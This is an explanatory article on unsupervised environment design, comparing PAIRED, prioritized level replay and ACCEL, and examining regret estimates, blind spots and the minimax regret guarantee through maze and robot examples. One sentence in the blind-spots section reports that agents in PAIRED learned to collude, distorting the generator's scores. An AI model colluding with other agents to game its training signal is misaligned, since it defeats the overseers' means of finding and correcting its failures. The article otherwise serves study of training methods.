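# Blind spots of automated adversaries that generate training environments

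## Levels, regret and blind spots

Unsupervised environment design is a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a program, rather than a person, chooses the situations an agent trains in. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an update rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's final abilities depend a good deal on the situations it trained in. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to drive only in the mountains and may drive arbitrarily badly on flat land.

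People can assemble the training mix by hand, but the work is slow and they miss cases. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed using an automated adversary that searches for situations in which the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. Its algorithm, PAIRED, and two later ones, prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, are the best known of this kind. Much of the research has used small mazes, simulated robots and racing games, but the idea is now also used to train language models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists adversarial environment design among the current ways to build their training environments, and *SPADE* (2026) trains a language model with an objective taken from PAIRED.

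Training against an adversary is appealing because it could guarantee how the agent does in the worst case. If the adversary always found the agent's worst avoidable failure, and training always fixed it, no large failure would remain in the end. But an adversary can miss failures, and those may well survive training.

### A mouse in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a small environment that is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A mouse starts somewhere on a 13-by-13 grid with walls, and a piece of cheese lies somewhere else. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the mouse has not reached it after 128 steps, the episode ends with no reward.

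The agent in training is the student. Its policy gives the probability of each possible move in every situation. The return is the total reward from an episode, with later rewards counting for slightly less. In this maze, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so cheese that is 20 moves away is worth at most 0.999 to the power 19, or about 0.98. For most purposes, this discount can be ignored, and a return of 1 means the mouse got the cheese and 0 means it did not. Because the student's behavior involves chance, the useful measure is the expected return, which is the average over many attempts. A mouse that finds the cheese half the time has an expected return of about 0.5.

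Many students also learn a value function, which predicts the return still to come from a given point. When the student is one step from the cheese, a good value function gives a number close to 1. The prediction can be wrong, especially in mazes unlike those the student has practised on. This matters because several methods use the student's own predictions to decide what it should train on next.

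In the mouse's maze the student receives the whole grid as input. Dennis and colleagues made their mazes harder by showing the student only a patch of 5 by 5 squares and the direction it is facing, so it has to explore. This is called partial observability, and it means the policy can't work from the true state of the maze. In the formal set-up of *TRACED* (2025), for instance, the policy chooses each action from the history of what the student has seen and done so far. Dennis and colleagues used a neural network with a memory to do this. If two mazes look identical up to a fork, and the cheese is to the left in one and to the right in the other, even a policy with memory can't take the shortest way in both.

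### Levels and the level space

A level is one fully specified training environment, in this case a complete maze with its walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. The level space is the set of all levels the designer allows.

The formal name for an environment with such a space is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process consists of

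- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations,
- a rule for how an action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state,
- a reward function and a discount factor.

The underspecified version adds a set of free parameters, usually written as Θ. Fixing the parameters at some value θ gives an ordinary process again, called a level. *COvolve* (2026) describes a UPOMDP as a set of such processes. Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change from one time step to the next, which suits a robot that an adversary pushes while it walks. In the mazes, the parameters stay fixed for the whole episode.

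Level spaces get large quickly. The mouse can start on any of 169 squares, the cheese can lie on any of the other 168, and each of the remaining 167 squares may or may not be a wall. That makes 169 × 168 × 2¹⁶⁷ mazes, more than 10⁵⁴. A training run will visit only a tiny fraction of them, and *PACE* (2026) gives this as the reason for having methods that select informative levels. The program that selects levels is the generator, which some papers call the teacher. It may build levels from nothing, edit old ones or pick from a random supply.

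### Three ways to choose a level

Return alone is a poor guide to where a student needs practice, because levels differ in how much return they offer. Regret corrects for this. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the student's expected return there:

Regret(π, θ) = max U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

U stands for expected return, π for the student's policy and θ for the level, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Four mazes show how regret and return come apart (discount ignored):

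| Maze | Best achievable return | Student's expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese reachable, student always finds it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese reachable, student finds it half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheese reachable, student never finds it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest generator, domain randomization, uses none of these numbers. It draws levels from a fixed random distribution, regardless of what the student can do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the special case in which every level has the same utility to the generator. It takes little compute and works where useful levels are common, but it is weak where they need structure that chance rarely produces. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives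 the example of mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the student can walk around the door and doesn't need the key. The door blocks the way in only a very small share of layouts, and those are potentially the hardest mazes to learn.

To find weaknesses, a second kind of generator searches for levels where the student's return is as low as possible. In the last two rows of the table, the maze that the student could solve but doesn't and the maze that nobody could solve both have a return of 0, so minimising return doesn't favour either one at first. But a student that moves partly at random will sometimes reach the cheese in the solvable maze, and training on that success raises its return there, while its return on the walled-off maze stays at 0. Over time the search therefore drifts towards impossible levels.

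Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed this directly when they took generators that keep a store of high-regret levels and changed only the score, from estimated regret to the negative of the student's average return. In most of their training set-ups, unsolvable mazes came to fill around 80% of the store. Random generation produces about 18% unsolvable mazes when the cheese is in the corner, where walls cut it off most easily. The students did badly even on ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever got a reward to learn from. The problem also occurs outside mazes. Dennis and colleagues let a return-minimising adversary apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there once they lifted the limit on the adversary's strength.

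Regret distinguishes the two mazes, because it is 1 for the solvable maze that the student fails and 0 for the unsolvable one. A regret-maximising generator therefore gains nothing by proposing the unsolvable maze. With discounting, mazes that the student never solves have higher regret when the cheese is closer. Regret is 0.99 when the cheese is 10 moves away and 0.91 when it is 100 moves away. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise describes regret as a way to prioritise the easiest levels that the agent cannot yet solve. As the student masters those levels, the generator has to propose harder ones, which creates an unplanned curriculum.

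All three rules predate reinforcement learning. Dennis and colleagues trace them to the theory of decisions under ignorance. Laplace proposed treating all cases as equally likely, Wald proposed making the worst outcome as good as possible, and Savage proposed making the worst regret as small as possible. Two examples from Dennis and colleagues show how the rules lead to different choices of the best policy.

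- Policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, and policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Wald's rule picks A, because 0 is better than −1. Savage's rule picks B, whose worst regret is 1 against 100 for A.
- One policy earns 75 on each of five levels. Five others each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. Averaging favours the policies that fail somewhere, by 80 to 75. Savage's rule favours the steady one, whose worst regret is 25 against 100.

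Savage's rule selects the minimax regret policy, the one whose largest regret over the level space is as small as possible. Whether training reaches such a policy depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

The early evidence for regret was still encouraging. Dennis and colleagues trained navigation agents in all three ways and tested them on mazes that a person had designed. In a maze called Labyrinth, the regret-trained agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random environments. In a harder maze called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The regret-trained agents did best in both mazes but still failed most trials. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

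### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a set of situations in which the student fails avoidably and which the generator produces too rarely for training to correct the failure.

"Fails" means regret is high. "Avoidably" means a policy working from the same observations could have succeeded there without failing on levels that look the same. Failure in the two mazes with the fork is not avoidable, because whichever way the student turns, it loses something in one of them. Regret is irreducible when no single policy can remove it because the student cannot tell apart levels that need different actions.

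Almost every level in the space is absent from training, but most of these levels are harmless, since a student that has learned to navigate will solve many mazes it has never seen. A level can also appear in training too rarely to change the student's behaviour. How often it must appear depends on the environment and the learning algorithm, so the definition of a blind spot should not set a fixed percentage. Because blind spots depend on which levels the generator supplies, they are specific to a generator and a training run. Mazes with a locked door may be a blind spot under random generation but not under a generator that finds them.

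Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested students trained mostly on mazes with the cheese in the top left corner. They kept the walls and starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The resulting heat maps show patches where certain students did badly, which they call blind spots. The maps cover one training run per method, so they show that such gaps exist but provide little evidence of how common they are.

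Three other kinds of failure are easy to mistake for blind spots.

Every policy fails on an unsolvable level, so there is nothing to correct and leaving the level out of training does no harm. But an unsolvable level and a solvable one that the student has not yet solved produce the same record, a row of zeros. In the mouse's maze, a shortest-path program can tell them apart. *SPADE* instead has a copy of the language model play the same environment with a privileged hint, and treats the environment as intractable if returns are still low. Mead and colleagues count any level that the student has never solved as "approximately unsolvable" and score it zero. Both methods are practical, but both can discard a solvable level that is beyond the current student.

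Other failures involve situations outside the level space. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there will drive on confidently beside a real ambulance when it should pull over. They also call this a blind spot, but they use the term for a state, as the agent represents it, in which the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent. A generator confined to that simulator could not have produced an ambulance, however good its search. The remedy is to widen the level space or improve what the agent can perceive. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, likewise do not expect their own methods to yield robust policies if the free parameters fit the target domain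 badly.

Finally, some failures do not affect the reward. Suppose some squares of the maze hold something fragile, and the designer wants the mouse to walk around them but left this out of the reward function. A mouse that tramples everything on the shortest path to the cheese earns the full return and has a regret of 0, so even a perfect regret-maximising generator would pass over that maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the levels that matter most for their argument, but concede that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

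With these set aside, a blind spot can arise at four places in the loop between generator and student:

- The generator may be unable to reach the relevant levels, or may propose them too rarely, which is a particular risk for methods that only select from a random supply.
- It may score levels wrongly, because the best achievable return is usually unknown and the common estimates of regret, as Mead and colleagues argue, favour levels that the student already solves often.
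- Its objective may point to the wrong levels even when the scores are exact, for instance when irreducible regret keeps some levels at the top of the ranking long after the student has learned all it can from them.
- The student's own behaviour feeds back into the scores and can distort them, and in PAIRED, according to *AI Finds A Way*, the agents learned to collude.

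## How PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL choose levels

PAIRED trains a neural network to build levels. PLR draws levels at random and replays the ones that seem most useful for training. ACCEL works like PLR but also makes small random changes to stored levels. None of the three can compute regret exactly, so each uses a score instead.

One maze works as an example for all of them. Five blocks form a dead-end corridor two squares deep, with the cheese at its inner end and its mouth facing away from the mouse. The student has learned to head straight for the cheese, so it usually gets stuck behind the corridor's back wall. It finds the way round in one attempt out of ten. Ignoring the discount, its regret is 0.9.

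### PAIRED

The name is short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The method trains three networks together: a generator, a protagonist and an antagonist. The protagonist is the student whose policy the designer wants in the end. The antagonist is a second student, and its job is to show what return is achievable. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
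2. Both students play it several times.
3. The program computes the level's score, which is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator's reward is the score, so levels like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

An unsolvable level scores 0, because neither student gets any reward. A level that both students always solve in the same time also scores 0. The generator gains only from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist often fails to solve.

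Using the antagonist's best return, rather than its average, brings the score closer to regret. Suppose two equally good students each solve a maze half the time. The difference between their averages is 0, but the protagonist's regret is 0.5. Over several attempts, the antagonist's best return is probably 1, so the score is near 0.5. Dennis and colleagues also found that using the best return reduced noise in the generator's reward.

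The PAIRED paper tested both the ordinary reward for reaching the goal and a reward based on the difference between the two students' returns. The students learned to solve more complex mazes with the ordinary reward, perhaps because the other student's luck makes the difference noisy. However, the agents in the well-known transfer tests trained with the difference-based reward.

The generator builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time, on the 169 squares inside the border. At each step its input is the unfinished maze, the step number and a random vector, which lets it build different mazes in different episodes. A block placed on an occupied square has no effect, so the generator can use fewer than 50. It makes 52 decisions for each maze and gets one score at the end.

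The building procedure matters a lot. In another version, the generator went through the squares in order and placed the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each. The protagonist learned to solve mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes, which give the students nothing to learn from and the generator no score to improve on.

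Suppose each student attempts the example maze four times. The protagonist fails all four attempts and the antagonist succeeds once, so the score is 1. The update then makes all of the generator's placements for that maze somewhat more likely, including blocks that have nothing to do with the corridor. It takes many more mazes to separate the blocks that mattered from the rest. If the antagonist is no better than the protagonist, it has about a two-in-three chance of failing all four attempts, in which case the generator gets no reward for a maze that should have scored high. Either way, PAIRED does not store the maze, so the corridor appears again only if the generator rebuilds it.

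PAIRED produced a curriculum in which mazes began with short paths and few blocks and became more complex as training went on, while the mazes from domain randomization stayed much the same. PAIRED's agents also did much better than those trained with domain randomization in transfer tests on Labyrinth, which is a spiral, and Maze, where the agent has to back out of dead ends.

That comparison probably favors PAIRED. In the 2021 follow-up, Jiang and colleagues noted that the domain randomization agents had trained on mazes with a budget of 25 blocks, half that of PAIRED's generator. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Random mazes with that many blocks already contain enough structure to train a good navigator.

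### Prioritized level replay

PLR addressed a different problem, how to choose training levels in benchmark games that create a new random level for each episode. Researchers usually trained on all levels equally often. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, asked whether the student would learn faster by returning to certain levels. Their method doesn't need to control how the game makes levels, but it must be able to reload earlier ones, for instance by reusing their random seeds.

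At the start of each episode, PLR decides at random between a new level and a replay. If it picks a new level, the student plays it and trains on it, and PLR records a score. If it picks a replay, it draws one of the earlier levels with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

The first part favours levels with high scores. PLR ranks all stored levels by score and gives each a weight that falls with its rank:

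P_score(i) = rank(i)^(−1/β) / Σ_j rank(j)^(−1/β)

A small β concentrates the replays on the top of the ranking. The second part favours levels that the student has not played for a long time:

P_stale(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here c is the number of episodes so far and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i. PLR includes the staleness part because a score reflects the student's ability when it last played the level. A level that was too hard 10,000 episodes ago may be just right now, and PLR can only detect this by replaying it. In the experiments, PLR beat equal sampling only when it used both parts.

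PLR's original score measures surprise, which is the average absolute difference between the student's value predictions and what then happened. The difference is small on levels the student has mastered and on levels far beyond its ability, where it comes to predict failure. It is largest on levels the student solves some of the time, so PLR replays those most. Surprise differs from regret, because a solvable level that the student reliably fails has a regret of 1 but almost no surprise.

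Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. The students trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Their test return, averaged over the games, was 28% higher than with equal sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. PLR also created a curriculum without any information on difficulty. In one family of obstructed mazes, it found no useful order for about 4,000 updates and then moved steadily towards harder levels. PLR with only 6,000 training levels did better on these mazes than equal sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion, although this result is based on three runs.

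### Robust PLR

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* connected PLR to regret. Jiang and colleagues made two changes and called the result robust PLR.

First, "Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" replaced surprise with an estimate of regret. The estimate is either positive value loss, which counts only outcomes that were better than predicted, or MaxMC, which compares the student's prediction with the best return the student has had on the level.

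Second, the student no longer learns from new random levels. It still plays them so that the program can score them, but the program updates the policy only after replays. With equal shares of new levels and replays, the program discards half the data, because training on random levels pulls the student towards policies that do well on typical, unstructured layouts, which worsens its worst-case performance.

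The full procedure for the mazes is as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, draw a random maze, let the student play it without learning, and compute the score. If the buffer of 4,000 mazes is full, the new maze replaces the one with the lowest replay probability, provided that the new score is higher.
2. Otherwise, draw a maze from the buffer by the replay formula, let the student play it and learn from it, and update its score.

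With β and ρ both set to 0.3, as in these experiments, the formula gives the top-ranked maze about a 61% chance of being the next replay, the second about 6% and the third less than 2%. The ranking changes quickly because every replay produces a new score.

The example maze now has to turn up by chance. If 25 blocks land at random on the 169 squares, they form the corridor around a given piece of cheese, facing a given way, in roughly one maze in 40,000. A run of 250 million steps includes about half a million random mazes, so the corridor would appear about a dozen times. When it does, the student predicts a return of about 0.1. If the student fails, as it does nine times out of ten, the score is around 0 and the maze is unlikely to enter the buffer. If it succeeds, the score is about 0.9 and the maze goes near the top of the ranking. The student then practises the maze repeatedly until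 it predicts 0.95 and gets 1. The score is then 0.05, and another maze soon replaces this one.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 250 million steps with a budget of 25 blocks, then tested each agent 100 times on each of eight maze types. The table shows mean test returns, where 1 is the maximum. Labyrinth 2 is a rotated Labyrinth, and Maze 2 is another maze with many dead ends.

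| Method | Labyrinth | Labyrinth 2 | Maze | Maze 2 | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-minimising generator | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

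Both versions of PLR needed well under 250 million steps to beat the result that PAIRED reached after 3 billion steps in the 2020 experiments. Robust PLR's advantage over ordinary PLR is less certain. It is statistically significant when both make the same number of policy updates, but robust PLR needs twice as many steps to make them. After the same number of steps, robust PLR averages 0.6 and ordinary PLR 0.5, with standard errors of about 0.1. The evidence for discarding data is stronger in a racing game that Jiang and colleagues also used. Robust PLR averaged 534 points on 20 copies of Formula One tracks with half as many updates as ordinary PLR, which averaged 408.

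The figures for Labyrinth and Maze deserve some caution, because Jiang and colleagues chose the training settings by performance on those two mazes and one other. They did not use Labyrinth 2 or Maze 2 to choose the settings, and the results on those mazes show a similar pattern.

### ACCEL

Robust PLR can only keep what chance supplies. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added a way to build on levels that have already proved useful. ACCEL stands for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It keeps robust PLR's buffer and its rule of learning only from replays, and it adds a step after each replay:

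1. Replay a stored level and update the policy.
2. Make a few random edits to the level. In the mazes, an edit adds a block, removes one or moves the goal, and each new version gets five edits.
3. Let the student play the edited level without learning, and score it by positive value loss.
4. Store the edited level if its score is high enough.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL edited only replayed levels that the student could already solve with low estimated regret. Editing a level that has become too easy produces new levels, some of which are hard again. ACCEL usually starts from very simple levels, such as empty rooms.

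ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This can't hold for every edit. In the example maze, removing the block behind the cheese opens a direct route, and adding a block in the mouth of the corridor makes the cheese unreachable. Both edits take the regret to about 0, and ACCEL drops the results. But an edit elsewhere in the maze leaves the problem intact and only changes how the maze looks. Other edits may add a block on each side of the mouth, which makes the corridor three squares deep. If the student finds that harder, the new maze enters the buffer and can be edited later. A corridor four squares deep needs nine blocks in the right places. Random placement would produce it less than once in 100 million mazes, so PLR would almost certainly never sample it. ACCEL can get there in small steps, as long as the mazes along the way score high enough to stay in the buffer.

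Parker-Holder and colleagues traced such family lines. In one, agents from all stages of training could solve the 27th generation of a maze, but only agents from later stages did well on the 63rd.

The main maze experiment with ACCEL used five runs per method and 20,000 policy updates, and the random mazes had 0 to 60 blocks. ACCEL solved 90% of trials across 12 test mazes, compared with 71% for robust PLR and 62% for domain randomization. It still solved 88% when it started from random mazes instead of empty rooms, so the easy start explains little of its lead here. ACCEL used about 13% more steps than PLR for the same number of updates. As in the 2021 experiments, three of the test mazes were also used to choose the settings, but ACCEL did well on the others too.

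The same agents then attempted mazes much larger than those they had trained on. On 51-by-51 grids, ACCEL solved 53% and PLR 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On 101-by-101 grids, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8% and PLR's to 4%.

The second test was BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Eight parameters define the terrain, and a return of 300 counts as solving it. These are the mean returns over six kinds of test terrain, from ten runs per method:

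| Method | Mean test return |
|---|---|
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 203 |
| ACCEL, starting from random terrain | 141 |
| Robust PLR | 103 |
| Domain randomization | 61 |
| PAIRED | −3 |
| Return-minimising generator | −6 |

Here the easy start accounts for a good part of the gain. Much of the random terrain is too hard to learn from, and a robot that falls loses 100 points, so some agents may learn to stand still to avoid falling. An easy start avoids this problem, but a designer has to know which levels are easy.

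Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with POET, an earlier method that evolves terrains alongside a population of walkers, each specialised in its own terrain. ACCEL created terrains of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% of the training steps, but its agents failed on most of the hardest ones. In a version with five parameters, they solved 12% of the most difficult class of terrain, compared with 1% for PLR. On six terrains that POET's specialists had mastered, the average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%.

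### Why selection beat a trained generator

Surprisingly, filtering randomly generated levels well works better than training a network to build the right ones. The filter is quite strict, since a buffer of 4,000 holds less than 1% of half a million mazes. In the mazes that PLR selected, the path to the goal grew longer throughout training, although the random generator never changed.

Replay also reacts faster. When the student masters a maze, that maze's score falls at the next replay and another maze moves up the ranking. PAIRED's generator changes only through many small updates, so by the time it has learned to exploit a weakness, the student may have overcome it. The generator also has trouble learning from its reward, because it receives only one number for more than 50 placements. In the racing game, it came to favour tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Training the generator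 takes more computing time as well. For 250 million steps, PAIRED took about 160 hours on one graphics processor, PLR 100 and domain randomization 40.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, which is that regret may depend on only a few of a level's many parameters, or in their terms have a low effective dimensionality. The example maze may contain 25 blocks, but five of them create the difficulty and the other 20 can lie almost anywhere. A huge number of mazes therefore expose the same weakness, and random search needs to find only one of them. If a weakness depended on nine blocks, or on 20, random search would lose this advantage.

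They offered this as an interpretation and did not measure how many parameters matter, but some of the other results fit it. With 50 blocks, agents trained with domain randomization alone solved nearly all the test mazes after 500 million steps, so useful structure must be common in those random levels.

In an appendix, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* compares three versions of ACCEL after 10,000 updates. Agents solved 79% of trials when the edits were random, 74% when a network was trained to make the edits that raise the score most, and 58% when extra random mazes replaced the edits. Building on earlier levels clearly helped, but learning how to edit them brought no benefit. With five runs, the gap between 79% and 74% is too small to conclude that learning did harm.

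A trained generator can still outperform selection. Mead and colleagues attribute trained generators' earlier poor results to the difficulty of working out which placements produced the score. Their method, DEGen, gives the generator feedback more often while it builds a level. Combined with a new regret estimate, DEGen consistently did better than existing methods, and its advantage grew with the size of the environment. Selection probably did better in the early comparisons because useful mazes were common enough to find by chance and the generators of the time learned slowly.

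### Use in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have kept PLR's buffer and replay formula more often than its original score. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still combines score and staleness, but bases the score on the student's step-by-step prediction errors. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the same replay formula to draw levels from its buffer. *PACE* also keeps a buffer, but makes a trial update on each candidate level and scores the level by how that update changes the policy's parameters.

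ACCEL and robust PLR are still standard baselines. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL, and treats ACCEL as the strongest replay-based baseline. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark with simulated four-legged robots, includes robust PLR, SFL, several variants of ACCEL, and a version of PAIRED with an evolutionary component. SFL selects levels by learnability, a score that is highest for levels the student solves half the time. None of the methods in this benchmark comes first on every measure.

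The original form of PAIRED is now used less often in practice for mazes and robots. Some methods still score a level by the gap between two players, as PAIRED did. For example, SPADE does this when training language models.

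## The minimax regret guarantee and what it assumes

The idea that an adversary can limit the student's worst shortfall comes from game theory. Treat training as a game in which the student picks a policy and the generator picks levels. The argument then has three premises:

1. The level space contains the situations that matter.
2. The generator picks the levels on which the student's true regret is highest.
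3. Training ends in a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

It follows that the student has a minimax regret policy.

The minimax regret guarantee follows from its premises, but each premise is hard to satisfy. A generator often can't produce the levels that matter, and it usually has only an estimate of regret. Even with both problems solved, the guarantee requires training to reach an equilibrium, and neither the PAIRED paper nor the robust PLR paper shows that it does.

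### From equilibrium to a bound

The student trains to maximise its return, but the argument requires it to minimise regret. These objectives are equivalent on any given mix of levels, because the best achievable return on a level doesn't depend on what the student does. The generator maximises the same regret that the student minimises, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the two sides are in equilibrium and the student's average regret on the generator's levels is v.

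- The generator can't do better, so no level in the space has a regret above v. The student's worst regret is v.
- The student can't do better either, so any other policy has an average regret of at least v on the same levels.
- A policy's worst regret is at least as large as its average. So every other policy has a worst regret of at least v.

The smallest possible worst regret can still be large. Suppose the time limit leaves no chance to turn back in the two mazes that look identical up to a fork. A student that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 1 in the other, so the generator would supply only the maze where the student fails. In equilibrium, the student turns left half the time, the generator supplies both mazes equally often, and the worst regret is 0.5. No policy has a lower worst regret, yet the student fails half its attempts. The bound also allows regrets of up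 to 0.5 on every other level. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this weakness in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

### When low regret means success

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that three conditions hold:

- Every return is clearly a success or a failure, and all successes are above all failures.
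- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread among successes, and larger than the spread among failures.
- There is a single policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The mouse's maze shows how the proof works. The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese at once, about 0.88 for reaching it on the last step, and 0 for failing. A policy that solves every solvable maze, however slowly, therefore never has a regret above about 0.12. A policy that fails on even one solvable maze has a regret of at least about 0.88 there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

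The theorem doesn't directly cover students that succeed only some of the time, since their expected returns fall between the two classes. It extends easily to them if every episode's return is exactly 0 or 1. A worst regret of 0.1 then means the student succeeds at least 90% of the time on every solvable level.

Training on a fixed distribution of levels has no such guarantee, whatever the weights. In the earlier example with five levels, one policy scored 75 on every level and five others each failed on one level. Dennis and colleagues point out that for any weighting of the levels, at least one of those five averages 80 or more. Maximizing the average therefore always selects a policy that fails on one level.

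The condition on the gap is easy to violate, and PAIRED's own mazes violate it. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where M is the step on which the agent reaches the goal and T is the time limit. Successes earn from nearly 1 down to 0.1 and failure earns 0, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between success and failure is only 0.1. Giving up on a maze whose shortest route takes 80% of the time limit produces a regret of just 0.28, while wasting 40% of the time limit in an easy maze produces a regret of 0.36. If thorough exploration slows the student down in easy mazes, the minimax regret policy could be to give up on long ones.

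The assumption that an all-solving policy exists is also restrictive. No such policy exists for the mazes with the fork. Where one exists, the student's network must also be able to represent it.

### The antagonist and the generator must act as one

PAIRED has no access to the best achievable return, so the antagonist's return stands in for it. This makes three players instead of two, and an ordinary equilibrium is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues add the condition that the antagonist and the generator are jointly a best response to the protagonist. In other words, no combination of a new antagonist policy and a new level would give a higher score. With that condition, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof goes as follows:

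1. Treat the antagonist and the generator as a single player that picks a policy and a level together.
2. This combined player earns the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist loses the same amount. The game now has two players and is zero-sum.
3. By the added condition, the combined player can't do better against this protagonist. The protagonist can't do better either, because the three players were in equilibrium. So the two sides are in a Nash equilibrium of the new game.
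4. On any level, the best antagonist policy is one that achieves the highest possible return there. The most that the combined player can earn is therefore the protagonist's true worst regret, and by the argument for two players the protagonist's policy makes this as small as possible.

The added condition matters because the generator and the antagonist may each be unable to raise the score unless the other changes too. In the earlier maze, the cheese lies in a dead-end corridor that opens away from the mouse. Suppose that both students solve every open room but always get stuck behind the corridor's back wall, and that the generator builds only open rooms. If only the generator changes, and builds the corridor, both students fail and the score stays at 0. If only the antagonist changes, and learns to walk round the corridor, the score also stays at 0 because no corridor ever appears. The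 protagonist cannot gain by changing either, so all three are in equilibrium, even though the protagonist's regret on the corridor is 1. The corridor is then a blind spot, and more training of the same kind gives the three no incentive to leave the equilibrium.

Without coordination, a weaker theorem still holds: in equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the score on the generator's level can't be above 0. The generator chose that level because no other scores higher, so no level has a score above 0. In the corridor example, this guarantee holds but is useless because both agents earn 0. It becomes useful only if the antagonist is good. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applied PAIRED to building web pages, notes that in practice the generator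 can't train the protagonist any further once the antagonist stops improving.

PAIRED's training does not force the antagonist and the generator to coordinate. Both benefit when the antagonist scores highly, but they are separate networks, and each learns from its own rewards as if the other were fixed. If the generator happens to build a corridor, the antagonist may still discover the way round it.

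Dennis and colleagues also tried two ways of strengthening the antagonist, because a single fixed one might stop improving. In one variant, a population of students played each maze, and the score was the best student's return minus the population's average. In the other, two students played, and whichever did better served as the antagonist. Both variants did worse than ordinary PAIRED, although they could still solve some trials in Labyrinth and Maze. Dennis and colleagues took the drop as a sign that coordination matters, since the generator no longer had a fixed antagonist to coordinate with. This fits the theory, but the variants also changed how the score was calculated. Each student in the population made only one attempt per maze, so luck could produce a positive score even when all the students were equally good. The drop may come from that noise rather than from the loss of coordination.

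### Training partly on random levels

PLR has no antagonist, but the original version has a different complication, because the student learns from random levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues model this as a game with two generators. With probability p the student gets a level from a generator that maximises regret, and otherwise it gets a random level. If this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst regret is at most

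R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

R* is the smallest worst regret that any policy could have, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible expected returns. (The inequality in the paper's formal statement points the other way, but the text and proof establish this upper bound.)

The student's policy is the best one for the whole mix, but another policy may be better on the regret-chosen levels alone. The random levels make up a share 1 − p of the mix, so they can shift any policy's average return by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). At worst they raise the student's average return by that much and lower the other policy's by as much, which gives the factor of 2.

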